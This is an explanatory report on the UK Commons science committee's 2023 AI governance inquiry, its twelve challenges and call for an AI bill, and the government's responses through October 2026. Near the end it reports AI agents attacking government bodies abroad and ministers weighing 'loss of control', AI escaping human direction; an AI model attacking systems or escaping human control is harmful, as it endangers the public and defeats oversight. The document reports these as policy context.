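# The UK Commons Science Committee's 2023 Report on AI Governance and Its Call for an AI Bill

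## The 2023 white paper and the committee's twelve challenges

On 31 August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report on how the United Kingdom should govern artificial intelligence (AI). The report lists twelve problems that any system of AI governance has to address. In it, the MPs urged the government to put a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, but the speech on 7 November 2023 contained no such bill.

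The committee had eleven members: six Conservatives (including the chair, Greg Clark), four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party. The prime minister's party therefore held a majority on a committee that was pressing him to legislate sooner than he had planned. Eight members attended the meeting on 19 July 2023 that approved the report, and the minutes record no vote on any of its 124 paragraphs.

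A select committee of this kind examines the spending, policies and administration of one government department. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, it chooses its own inquiries, gathers written and oral evidence and publishes its findings, to which the government usually has 60 days to reply. Ministers cannot sit on the committee or be forced to appear before it, as the Institute for Government's *Select committees* points out, and government replies often come late. The government does not have to adopt a committee's recommendations, so committees rely on publicity and cross-party agreement. Chairs therefore try to get every member to support a report.

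The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament. The government writes it, and the King reads it out in the House of Lords. Its main function is to announce priorities and "list the bills" planned for the session, according to UK Parliament's *King's Speech*. The government can still introduce bills later that the speech left out, as the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* notes.

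### The white paper

The policy the MPs examined was five months old when their report appeared. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had presented the UK government's white paper, a formal statement of policy titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It proposes regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers argued that a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as similar software used in medical diagnosis, so they declined to write rules for chatbots as such.

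In place of rules, they set out five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their lives, and the people responsible for them should keep assessing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when, how and why an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- **Fairness.** AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
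- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its supply and use.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to contest a harmful decision, although the government added that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress for now.

Existing regulators were to apply these principles, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for banking and insurance. Each would interpret the principles for its own field, use its existing powers, and issue guidance to businesses. The UK government rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of the existing ones. It also kept the principles out of law at first, because it feared that "rigid and onerous" requirements would hold back innovation and be hard to revise as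 the technology changed.

Some regulators had already told ministers that they doubted they had the statutory basis even to consider the principles. In response, the government proposed a due-regard duty, which would legally require regulators to take the five principles into account. It expected to introduce the duty after a trial period without legislation, "when parliamentary time allows". A regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could then decide that its sector needed no action on a particular one. The duty would have placed no direct obligation on the companies that build or use AI.

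The government also said it would drop the duty if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. Donelan (2023) was even more tentative in *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, a letter sent to Clark on the same day, saying only that such a duty "may be required".

Many regulators applying the same five principles could easily end up with conflicting guidance, and businesses had complained about that risk. So the UK government promised six central support functions, which it would run itself to begin with:

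- monitoring whether the framework worked;
- assessing AI risks across the economy;
- scanning for new trends and for gaps in regulation;
- supporting testbeds and "sandboxes", schemes in which regulators help firms to try out new products;
- educating businesses and the public;
- keeping the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries.

A more detailed list later in the white paper adds a seventh, which is to help regulators apply the principles consistently. Ministers planned to issue the principles and initial guidance within six months, but a draft register of AI risks only after a year or more.

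The government thought specific regulation of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, was "premature". It conceded that no single regulator was likely to have these models within its remit, and it raised the possibility of a legal requirement to report models above a certain size.

### The inquiry

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The inquiry covered the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the government's plans. The committee received over 100 written submissions and heard from 24 people in person, including AI researchers, executives from Google and Microsoft, a science teacher, a police intelligence director and the head of the actors' union Equity.

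The committee published interim findings because the technology was moving so fast. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told MPs that large generative models had surprised even people very close to the field. To illustrate the point, the committee opened its report with a bland but serviceable paragraph introducing AI governance, then disclosed in the next paragraph that ChatGPT had written it.

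Sixteen of the 24 witnesses had appeared by the day the white paper came out, so most of the oral evidence concerns AI in general rather than the policy as published. The committee cited industry support from Jen Gennai of Google and Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK, but they had praised a principles-based approach on 22 February, five weeks before the final version came out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, appeared afterwards. He saw many advantages in tailoring rules to context and thought that putting the principles into practice would be the hard part.

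### The twelve challenges

For most of the twelve challenges, the committee gave a one-sentence definition and summarised what witnesses had said without proposing a solution, explaining that the best responses were "not always—at this stage—obvious". It then asked the government to say how it would address all twelve. The committee's firm requests, chiefly for an AI bill and a review of regulators' resources and powers, are elsewhere in the report.

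The first challenge is that AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable, usually through its training data. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the committee that datasets contain the biases of the people who compile them, which a model "will faithfully reproduce" unless somebody corrects for them. Submissions mentioned recruitment tools that linked women's names with traditionally female roles, and racial bias in insurance pricing. Manish Patel, whose company Jiva.ai developed software to recognise possible prostate cancer on MRI scans, said that such tools could not automatically remove the bias in formulas doctors already use, such as the Body Mass Index, which goes back to a study of men's heights and weights in the 1830s.

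The privacy challenge is that AI can identify people, and use information about them, in ways the public does not want. The committee examined in detail the use of facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, described two techniques. In live facial recognition, cameras film passers-by and software compares measurements of their faces with a watchlist drawn up for that deployment. In retrospective facial recognition, officers compare an image with those on the Police National Database. Chiswick said the Met had deployed live facial recognition six times so far in 2023, including at the coronation of King Charles III, with four true alerts and no false ones. Two of the alerts led to arrests, and in the other two cases officers had the right person but decided an arrest was unnecessary.

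Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had tested the software. It scores how closely two faces match, and the operator chooses the score at which it raises an alert. At a lower threshold, the system flags more people, including more of the wrong people. Mansfield's team found that at low thresholds the errors showed a bias against black men and women, though Mansfield believed the Met had been operating above that range.

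The campaign group Big Brother Watch interpreted the same study less favourably. The difference in false matches between black and non-black people became statistically significant below a threshold of 0.6, and the group said it had seen documents showing that the Met often used lower thresholds in 2017 and 2018, sometimes as low as 0.55. It added that the force's policy still appeared to let the threshold vary.

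These accounts are compatible. The 2017 and 2018 settings were about five years old by the time of the hearing, so they do not contradict Mansfield on current practice. Chiswick's clean record rests on four alerts, far too few to show whether the system errs more often with one group than another. Who should decide the threshold remained in dispute. Birtwistle told MPs that without a comprehensive regulatory framework, nothing guaranteed that police systems would be reasonably accurate or that their use would stay proportionate. The committee reported all this under its privacy challenge, although much of the argument was about bias. It reached no view on whether or how the police should use the technology.

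Misrepresentation, the third challenge, covers fake material that shows people saying or doing things they never did. The evidence dealt mostly with reputations and elections, but the most concrete example concerned banks. Many verify telephone customers by voice recognition, and AI could already copy a person's voice well enough to threaten that check.

The next two challenges are access to data and access to "compute", meaning processing power. The most powerful AI needs a great deal of both, and few organisations have either. Andrew Hopkins, who ran the drug discovery company Exscientia, told the committee that 40% of its staff were laboratory biologists whose work was to generate data, which suggests how expensive good data is for a firm that does not already own it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a law that would give researchers access to the data stores of the largest technology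 companies. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, warned that university researchers risked falling behind private developers as compute requirements grew. The government planned a new supercomputer and a dedicated AI research facility, but its white paper expressly excluded access to data and compute from the regulatory framework.

Some AI models produce results that cannot be explained, which the committee called the Black Box challenge. The law firm Burges Salmon said that the better a model performs, the less explainable it is likely to be. Witnesses disagreed about how much that matters. Shadbolt called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems would be opaque and wanted society to demand better. A group of medical researchers in Birmingham argued that doctors already use treatments nobody fully understands, and that explainability should not be an absolute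 requirement for a tool that has proved safe and effective. The white paper's wording, "appropriate" explainability, is compatible with both positions.

The committee defined the open-source challenge by giving both sides of the disagreement. It said that publishing a model's code may promote transparency and innovation, while keeping it private may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licensing, wanted the capacity to develop AI spread widely. For the opposing view, the committee quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected that it would one day be "quite easy" to do great harm with such models and thought it made sense not to disclose them. OpenAI had given both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of its GPT-4 model, and outsiders could not tell how much each reason had mattered.

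The copyright challenge concerns AI developers' use of other people's work. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, told MPs that anyone who uses another person's work needs permission, and that he had no evidence of any company approaching his industry for a licence to train AI. In February 2023, after criticism from the creative industries, the government withdrew a plan to let developers mine copyrighted text and data for any purpose. A narrower 2014 exception for non-commercial research remained in place. Libraries and archives regretted the withdrawal. The Intellectual Property Office was working on a voluntary code, with legislation as a possible fallback, but this too lay outside the white paper's framework.

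The liability challenge is to decide whether the developer, the provider or the user should pay when someone uses an AI tool to do harm. This is difficult because one company may train a model, another may build a product on it and a third may buy the product. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the committee that responsibility should be allocated according to which part of the supply chain was most likely to cause harm and who could in practice comply. That is a sensible test, though a developer whose model is used by many other companies has an interest in sharing liability with them. In the white paper, the UK government had judged it "too soon" to decide anything about liability. Ministers had already said that they would not act on four of the twelve challenges (liability, data, compute and copyright) through the new framework, at least for the time being.

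Vallance thought AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution did, and wanted the government to work out in advance which sectors would suffer most and how to retrain people. Osborne expected AI to take over routine, repetitive tasks very quickly. Milward called AI "a co-pilot, not an autopilot", which was partly marketing, since Microsoft was about to announce a product named Copilot. Paul Fleming of the union Equity acknowledged that some of its members were losing work but, more surprisingly, also saw "a whole new frontier of income potential" for them.

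The eleventh challenge is international coordination. AI crosses borders, and the committee thought its governance must too, but the main jurisdictions were taking different approaches. The European Union was negotiating an AI Act that sorted systems by risk and banned some uses, while the White House was asking developers to voluntarily act responsibly. One academic association warned the committee that the EU and the United States would probably set the standards for everyone else. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hoped to give the UK a leading role by hosting a global summit on AI safety that autumn.

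The committee put the existential challenge last and worded it cautiously. It wrote that some people think AI is a major threat to human life, and that if that is a possibility, "governance needs to provide protections for national security". Two of the people it quoted worked for the government. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the new Foundation Model Taskforce on AI safety, had written in the *Financial Times* that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Matt Clifford, an adviser on AI, had said that within two years models might be dangerous enough to "kill many humans, not all humans".

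Osborne thought the warnings could come true and saw international controls on nuclear weapons as a model for the response. His co-researcher Michael Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that in fact kills everyone. If all governments understood what the button did, he argued, none would race to reach it. The committee acknowledged that achieving this shared understanding, and setting up inspections to match, would be a significant diplomatic and technical problem.

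Among the sceptics, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, had complained that talk of human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. The UK government took a position between the two camps. In the white paper, it classed existential risks as "high impact but low probability" and left its central risk function to monitor them.

The committee did not say which side it believed, but an earlier passage suggests its view. There it wrote that AI should not be seen as magic or as creating sentient machines "capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", and that it was like other technologies, in that humans instruct a tool and use its output. This already fit poorly with the white paper, in which ministers had defined AI partly by its autonomy and noted that some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control. Sentience aside,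 the claim looks badly out of date in December 2026, when AI models routinely work as agents that choose their own steps towards a goal, and developers use them to help build the next models.

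## The call for a short AI bill and the government's refusal, August 2023 to February 2024

### The committee's argument

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee offered few solutions to the twelve challenges, but it clearly called for legislation. It agreed with ministers on much, including that working through existing regulators was "a sensible starting point" because new ones take time to establish. But it warned that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology.

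The MPs argued that the government had already given sufficient reason for a bill. It had said that it expected to place a due-regard duty on regulators, and only Parliament can create such a legal duty. The MPs thought "that commitment alone" justified a bill. The parliamentary session opening in November 2023 would be the last before a general election, and they thought that waiting until after the election would make a new law unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone followed and be "hard to displace".

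The forecast about timing held up and was, if anything, optimistic, since late 2025 passed without an AI act. The last step of the argument is weaker. There may well have been demand for an alternative to the EU's act. The committee cited a report that the act might not be fully in force until 2026, and it had heard industry criticism of the draft: Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called it "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK objected to its fixed list of high-risk uses. But a law telling British regulators to consider five principles would hardly have given a company in Paris or California a rulebook to follow instead of the EU's. The MPs seem to have meant something looser, that a country with its own law would have more influence when others wrote theirs.

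The proposed bill was narrow. It would have placed a duty on regulators, but it would not have licensed AI developers, required anyone to test a model or banned any use of AI. The committee left room for "any further requirements that may emerge" and wanted the government to check whether regulators needed new powers. In public, Clark put more weight on the question of powers. At the report's launch, PoliticsHome quoted him as saying that the government needed to "act through legislation to make sure there's not a gap" in what regulators could do.

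The committee tended to conflate a duty with a power. One clause could have created the duty, but it would not have given regulators any more power over companies. New powers would have required somebody to find the gaps first, and then probably separate provisions for each regulator concerned. The MPs asked ministers what work they had done on the possible contents of a bill.

In its formal recommendation, the committee asked the government to confirm whether it would legislate "in the next Parliament", which literally means after the election. The preceding paragraph makes clear that this was a slip and that the committee meant the next session.

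The committee published its report two months before the government's AI safety summit. It asked for the bill to be included in the King's Speech, which came five days after the summit closed, but did not ask Parliament to pass a law before the summit. The committee urged the government "to accelerate, not to pause" its work on governance. It did not want companies to stop developing AI, and it doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. It also noted that firms with a lead sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out.

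### The government's case for waiting

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had outlined the government's position before the report appeared. On 4 July 2023 he told the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that ministers could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He said they first had to work out which safety features and guard rails they wanted. He thought the early stages might only require officials to get access to the models and evaluate them.

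Donelan, the science secretary, developed this in the Commons on 9 November, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She said that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next set of AI models would come out within six months. She also argued that ministers needed to understand the risks better "before we insert long-term fixed solutions". Voluntary agreements with developers could start at once, she argued, and testing would produce the evidence for a better law later.

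The government's argument was reasonable for the most advanced models, since nobody knew what the next generation would be able to do, and officials did get an agreement on testing within months. It was a much weaker reply to the committee, whose bill would not have applied to those models or interfered with testing them. The government could have pursued both the bill and the testing, and if laws take a year, that was also a reason to start early.

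The timing of the election partly supported Donelan's calculation. Sunak called it for July 2024, so the new session lasted less than seven months, and a bill that took the average of a year would have failed when Parliament was dissolved. A one-clause bill might have passed faster, especially as Labour wanted more regulation.

### The Bletchley summit

The government held its summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for it, described the results to the committee a week later. In the summer, Clifford said, the organisers would probably have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from that hearing, they came away with four further things:

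- the Bletchley declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models;
- a report on the state of the science, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair;
- an agreement that governments would test new models before their release;
- two more summits, in South Korea and France.

The committee had wanted invitations to the summit to go to "as wide a range of countries as possible". When it published its report, it was unclear whether China would be invited. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, was visiting the country that week. The government invited China, which signed the declaration along with 27 other countries and the EU. Donelan told MPs that there could be no serious conversation about AI without the leading AI nations. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party complained that the UK government had shut out the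 devolved administrations, and Labour's Kevin Brennan said the creative industries were bitterly disappointed at being excluded. Donelan replied that AI was not a devolved matter and that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everyone.

The committee had also asked for a forum in which liberal democracies could develop "enhanced mutual protection" against states and others hostile to their values. A session on the second day of the summit came close to this, though it dealt with model testing rather than mutual protection in general. While Donelan chaired a meeting of ministers from all the countries, including China, Sunak chaired what Clifford called a "like-mindeds-only" session with the companies. There, nine developers agreed to work with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia on testing their next models for the most extreme risks. Clifford denied that China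 had refused to take part. He said the two groups of governments had different companies to deal with, because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western ones had none inside it. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, pointed out that this could change.

Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments in the tests. Private companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. And OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4 in 2022, but it would lose customers with each month it spent testing its next model. The agreement had no legal force, however. When Labour's Dawn Butler asked about this, Clifford said the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Governments would test the models in the form the public would use, and had not asked for the model weights,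 the numbers a model learns in training.

The committee's third request, that its twelve challenges form the basis of the discussions, was not met. As the summit closed, Clark praised it but said that existential risk from frontier AI was "just one of the 12 governance challenges". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023) lists problems that Clark said needed an urgent response, including bias, faked speech, the identification of individuals and the dispute over open-source models.

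Clifford thought this division between present and future risks was overdone. He told the committee that the summit's sessions had also covered bias and social harm. In one demonstration, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice if the user appeared to be working class. But he conceded that countries disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue, and that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk.

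### The King's Speech and the question of powers

The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill, which Clark called "disappointing". He repeated that the speech was the last chance to pass significant legislation before the election. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he said that the EU and the United States had both moved closer to setting the standards since August, and that by 2025 it might be "too late for the UK's approach to become the international standard".

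The committee had expected to question Donelan the next day. Instead it heard from Clifford, who came at short notice and had three days left in the job, and from Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology in Donelan's department. Tracey Crouch, a Conservative, asked Mian why the government thought an AI bill unnecessary. He replied that "we have not yet seen evidence that regulators lack the powers" to deal with the risks they faced. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, had published its view of how data protection law applied to AI and had taken enforcement action. Mian said ministers would reconsider if regulators reported gaps.

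Clark asked whether anyone had looked for gaps. Mian said the department's assessment was that the Information Commissioner needed no additional powers. Clark asked to see the assessment, and Mian offered to follow up on the request. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) from disrupting an election. Mian did not know, and said the department was considering the question for its response to the white paper consultation.

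This exchange was the most damaging for the government because an election was due within about a year, Sunak had raised deepfakes the week before, and the department had decided against a bill without settling whether the responsible regulator could act. Clark said it would be "the most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so fast and no regulator's powers needed adjusting.

Mian's best answer was that Parliament was already updating the law. It had just passed the Online Safety Act, which gave new powers to the communications regulator, Ofcom, and it was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. He called the decision on further legislation "really finely balanced". Clark thought this proved the opposite, since two regulators were getting updated powers because a bill happened to be available, and the others had no such bill.

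Clifford admitted that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission, but suggested that AI mostly makes existing problems bigger. Using it to fake a picture of an MP, for example, is the same offence as using older photo-editing software, but AI makes the offence easier to commit in bulk. If so, regulators would need more people and skills rather than more powers, except for general-purpose models. That is plausible for many regulators, and Clark granted that they might have the powers they needed, but he said the committee thought this was "worth checking" rather than assuming.

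Clark also disputed the claim that Britain was ahead. A draft White House memorandum would make every US government agency appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and the vice-president, Kamala Harris, had said the new American safety institute would issue technical guidance to regulators. Mian said it was too early to say whether the British institute would do the same. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms, but by Clark's count it had produced six reports in more than a year.

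The committee was less united than its report had suggested. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, told the witnesses he was not sure there was still complete agreement on the need for legislation. On a visit to Boston in September, the MPs had met Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought existing law covered almost everything.

In the Commons on 9 November, Labour's Matt Rodda also criticised the government for including a bill on London's pedicabs in the King's Speech but not one on frontier AI. He asked how ministers would compel a new company to join the voluntary scheme, or stop an existing member from leaving it. Labour wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, a different law from the one the committee had proposed. Clark spoke next and returned to the due-regard duty, asking Donelan to use the forthcoming consultation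 response to reconsider. She replied, "Absolutely, we will eventually have to legislate," but said there was no need to rush.

In a written question later that month, an MP asked what evidence the department had that regulators' powers were sufficient. Saqib Bhatti, one of Donelan's junior ministers, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2023) with a list of guidance and reports that regulators had published. He said that officials were talking to regulators about their readiness, and that this work might lead the government to consider extra powers in future. The list shows that regulators were active on AI, but not that they had the power to enforce their guidance.

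### The written response and Donelan's hearing

The government's formal reply to the interim report was late. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, by Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, 2023), gave the expected date as 31 October, but the committee published the reply on 16 November. Ministers agreed with the twelve challenges. According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, they linked several of them, including bias, liability and copyright, to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Ministers did not want to rush to legislate, and preferred to learn more about what AI could do and how it could be regulated.

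Much of the rest of the reply described work already under way, such as the summit, the AI Safety Institute and a new team to monitor AI risks. The *AI Governance Update* from Bristows, another law firm, said a great deal of the reply repeated earlier statements. Accepting the twelve challenges committed the government to very little, and ministers rejected the committee's more specific call for a bill.

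Clark also wrote to Donelan about AI governance on 10 November, two days after the hearing with Mian, and Donelan replied on 24 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

Donelan finally appeared before the committee on 13 December and told Clark not to expect an AI bill in the current session. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from that day contains the clearest statement of the disagreement. Donelan warned that hasty legislation could stifle innovation, as some member states feared the EU's act would. Clark asked how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles could do that. Donelan did not name any harm but said regulators had to obey the law anyway, and that the duty was only one of the things people might want in legislation.

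Clark reminded Donelan that it was the one thing the white paper had said the government expected to legislate for. Donelan answered that ministers would have to legislate for it eventually, but she thought it "very peculiar" to legislate on a single aspect of AI in a one-clause bill. Clark concluded that she had a broader bill in mind. She would not confirm this, saying that the government had not decided its contents or timing. The white paper promised to act "when parliamentary time allows", but did not say that this would be within the current Parliament.

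The government's grounds for refusal had shifted in five weeks. Mian had said there was no evidence that a new law was needed. Donelan accepted that a law would come, but objected that this one was too small to be worth passing by itself. Her objection has some merit, because parliamentary time is scarce and a government that expects to legislate on AI within a few years may prefer to do it once. But it does not address the committee's point about the calendar, since waiting for a bigger bill meant leaving it to whoever won the election.

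Metcalfe told Donelan that the government had been right to leave AI out of the King's Speech. "Everyone has been running around going, 'Legislate, legislate', but what?" he asked. This was a fair criticism of the wider debate, although his own committee had given at least a minimal answer in August.

### The February 2024 response

Donelan's promised response to the white paper consultation was also delayed. The consultation closed in June 2023. Ministers told the committee in November to expect a response by the end of the year, but in December Donelan postponed it to the new year. The response appeared on 6 February 2024.

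The government kept its non-statutory approach, so the five principles stayed out of law. It recognised that binding requirements would eventually be necessary. But it would legislate only when "confident" that this was the right thing to do, according to Mondaq's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation*. This test left the decision entirely to ministers' judgement.

The new element in the UK government's response was a section on the case for new responsibilities for companies that build "highly capable general-purpose AI systems". The accompanying announcement, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, refers to "targeted binding requirements" for the small number of organisations doing this. The law firm Cooley interpreted the aim as filling gaps in existing regulation. Its *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* explains that any such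 rules would follow the white paper's five principles and apply to very few companies.

Computer Weekly's *UK government responds to AI whitepaper consultation* reported that ministers were only considering these rules and called their ideas "initial thinking". But their reasoning had changed since November, when Donelan presented voluntary agreements as the quick alternative to legislation. By February, the same article reported, the government thought voluntary measures were likely to be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most powerful systems. This was close to what Rodda had argued in the Commons.

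The committee had asked for a duty on regulators covering every use of AI, whereas ministers were now considering duties on a handful of developers. Clark nevertheless welcomed the further detail, particularly the government's plan to analyse gaps in regulation, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. The government planned to publish an update on the possible rules for developers by the end of 2024, but it lost the election before then.

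## From the committee's final report to the legislation debated in 2026

### The final report of May 2024

The committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called the election. UK Parliament lists the inquiry as ending that day, after 19 months. The MPs no longer asked for an immediate bill. They endorsed the policy of letting existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, but told the next government to "stand ready" to introduce AI-specific legislation if existing law, the regulators and the developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

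To let Parliament see how ministers were judging the need for a law, the committee also asked the government to explain what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It asked for quarterly reports to Parliament on whether those criteria had been met.

This was a retreat from the committee's August 2023 position, but the last session before the election was now over, and the committee could only address whoever won. The new request improved on the old one in one way, since ministers who wanted to wait would have had to publish their reasons every quarter. It is unclear whether any government ever produced such a report.

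### Labour's promise

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The party won the election on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. In the King's Speech on 17 July, his government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The speech named a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but no AI bill, so ministers had not committed themselves to legislating on AI in that session.

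Unlike the committee's bill, this law would have bound developers directly, and Labour had no plans to put the white paper's five principles into law.

The Labour government published its reply to the final report on 10 January 2025, according to UK Parliament, more than seven months after the report, partly because of the election. Ministers agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and promised to consult on it. They also promised to put AISI, the government body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing. This would establish the institute in law, so a later minister could not close it by a simple administrative decision. Requiring companies to hand over their models would take a separate power.

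The reply went further than the committee had on the principle of legislating. Ministers already accepted the case for legislation, so quarterly reports on whether that case had been made now had little purpose. The reply did not tell Parliament when ministers would act.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

Three days after the reply, Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth written by Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit. By then, ministers were seeking investment from the American companies they had promised to regulate.

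In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the AI bill, which ministers had planned to publish before Christmas 2024, would not appear before the summer. Its Labour sources said ministers wanted to align themselves with the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

In June the paper reported a longer delay. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, and it would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. The House of Lords had spent weeks fighting the government over AI and copyright, which gave ministers a political reason to combine the two subjects. But this tied a fairly narrow measure on testing to one of the most contested questions in AI policy. Donelan had made a similar argument in December 2023, when she called it peculiar to legislate on a single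 aspect of AI, and in both cases the government put off a small bill in favour of a larger one it had not written.

The promised consultation had still not appeared by then, and it is unclear whether it ever did.

The closest match to the committee's original proposal was the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbench peer, introduced in November 2023. It would have created an AI authority to check that regulators were taking account of AI and to look for gaps in their responsibilities. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it failed the same month when Parliament closed for the election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. It had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026, and private members' bills cannot be carried over to the next session.

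Government bills can be carried over from one parliamentary session to the next. *Cyber security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reports that the King's Speech on 13 May 2026 confirmed the carry-over of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers later used this bill for their AI proposals.

Officials under Starmer had reportedly worked on a requirement for developers to have their models tested before release, but that work had lapsed by September 2026. By July of that year, Andy Burnham had succeeded Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT, the department responsible for AI policy. Peers raised this in an urgent question that month. According to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026), the question put the new administration under pressure to explain its strategy and funding for AI and science.

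After that, responsibility for AI seems to have spread across more of government, although it also gained political weight. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet, and Narayan made his main announcements through the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. DSIT's other work appears to have gone partly to an enlarged business department and partly to the culture department, which regained "digital" in its title. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) came jointly from four public bodies.

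### The minister's statement of October 2026

Burnham's government came under pressure to legislate that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), an openDemocracy article, describes two causes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that AI companies were failing to act responsibly. There was also a series of reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

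Narayan first answered that Britain hardly needed a law. At Labour's conference he said the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan had overstated copyright law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, which is not the same as a ban.

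Narayan's argument has a more basic problem. The attacks that had caused the alarm involved agents made by American companies. A rule that discouraged companies from training models in Britain would not stop models trained elsewhere from being used in Britain or against it.

Narayan (2026) took a different position on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he added that the government would not rely on law alone. His model was the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the state employed inspectors, at first only four. He compared the inspectorate with the expertise of AISI, which had more than a hundred technical staff.

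The comparison supports the case for a law as well as for expertise. The first factory inspectors enforced an Act of Parliament and had a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI still depended on persuasion. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release. It had raised the matter at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. The effort succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A government with a legal right to test models would not have had to negotiate to keep its access.

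Most of the statement concerned the government's own defences. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security weaknesses in 18 departments' software, and Narayan announced that the work would be urgently extended. Officials were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, would chair a new AI taskforce reporting to the prime minister.

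The part about legislation was brief and tentative. Ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Narayan gave three examples of what they were looking at:

- how organisations could identify and report near misses;
- how they could reduce the risks that AI creates across their operations;
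- how the government could investigate AI incidents properly and share the lessons.

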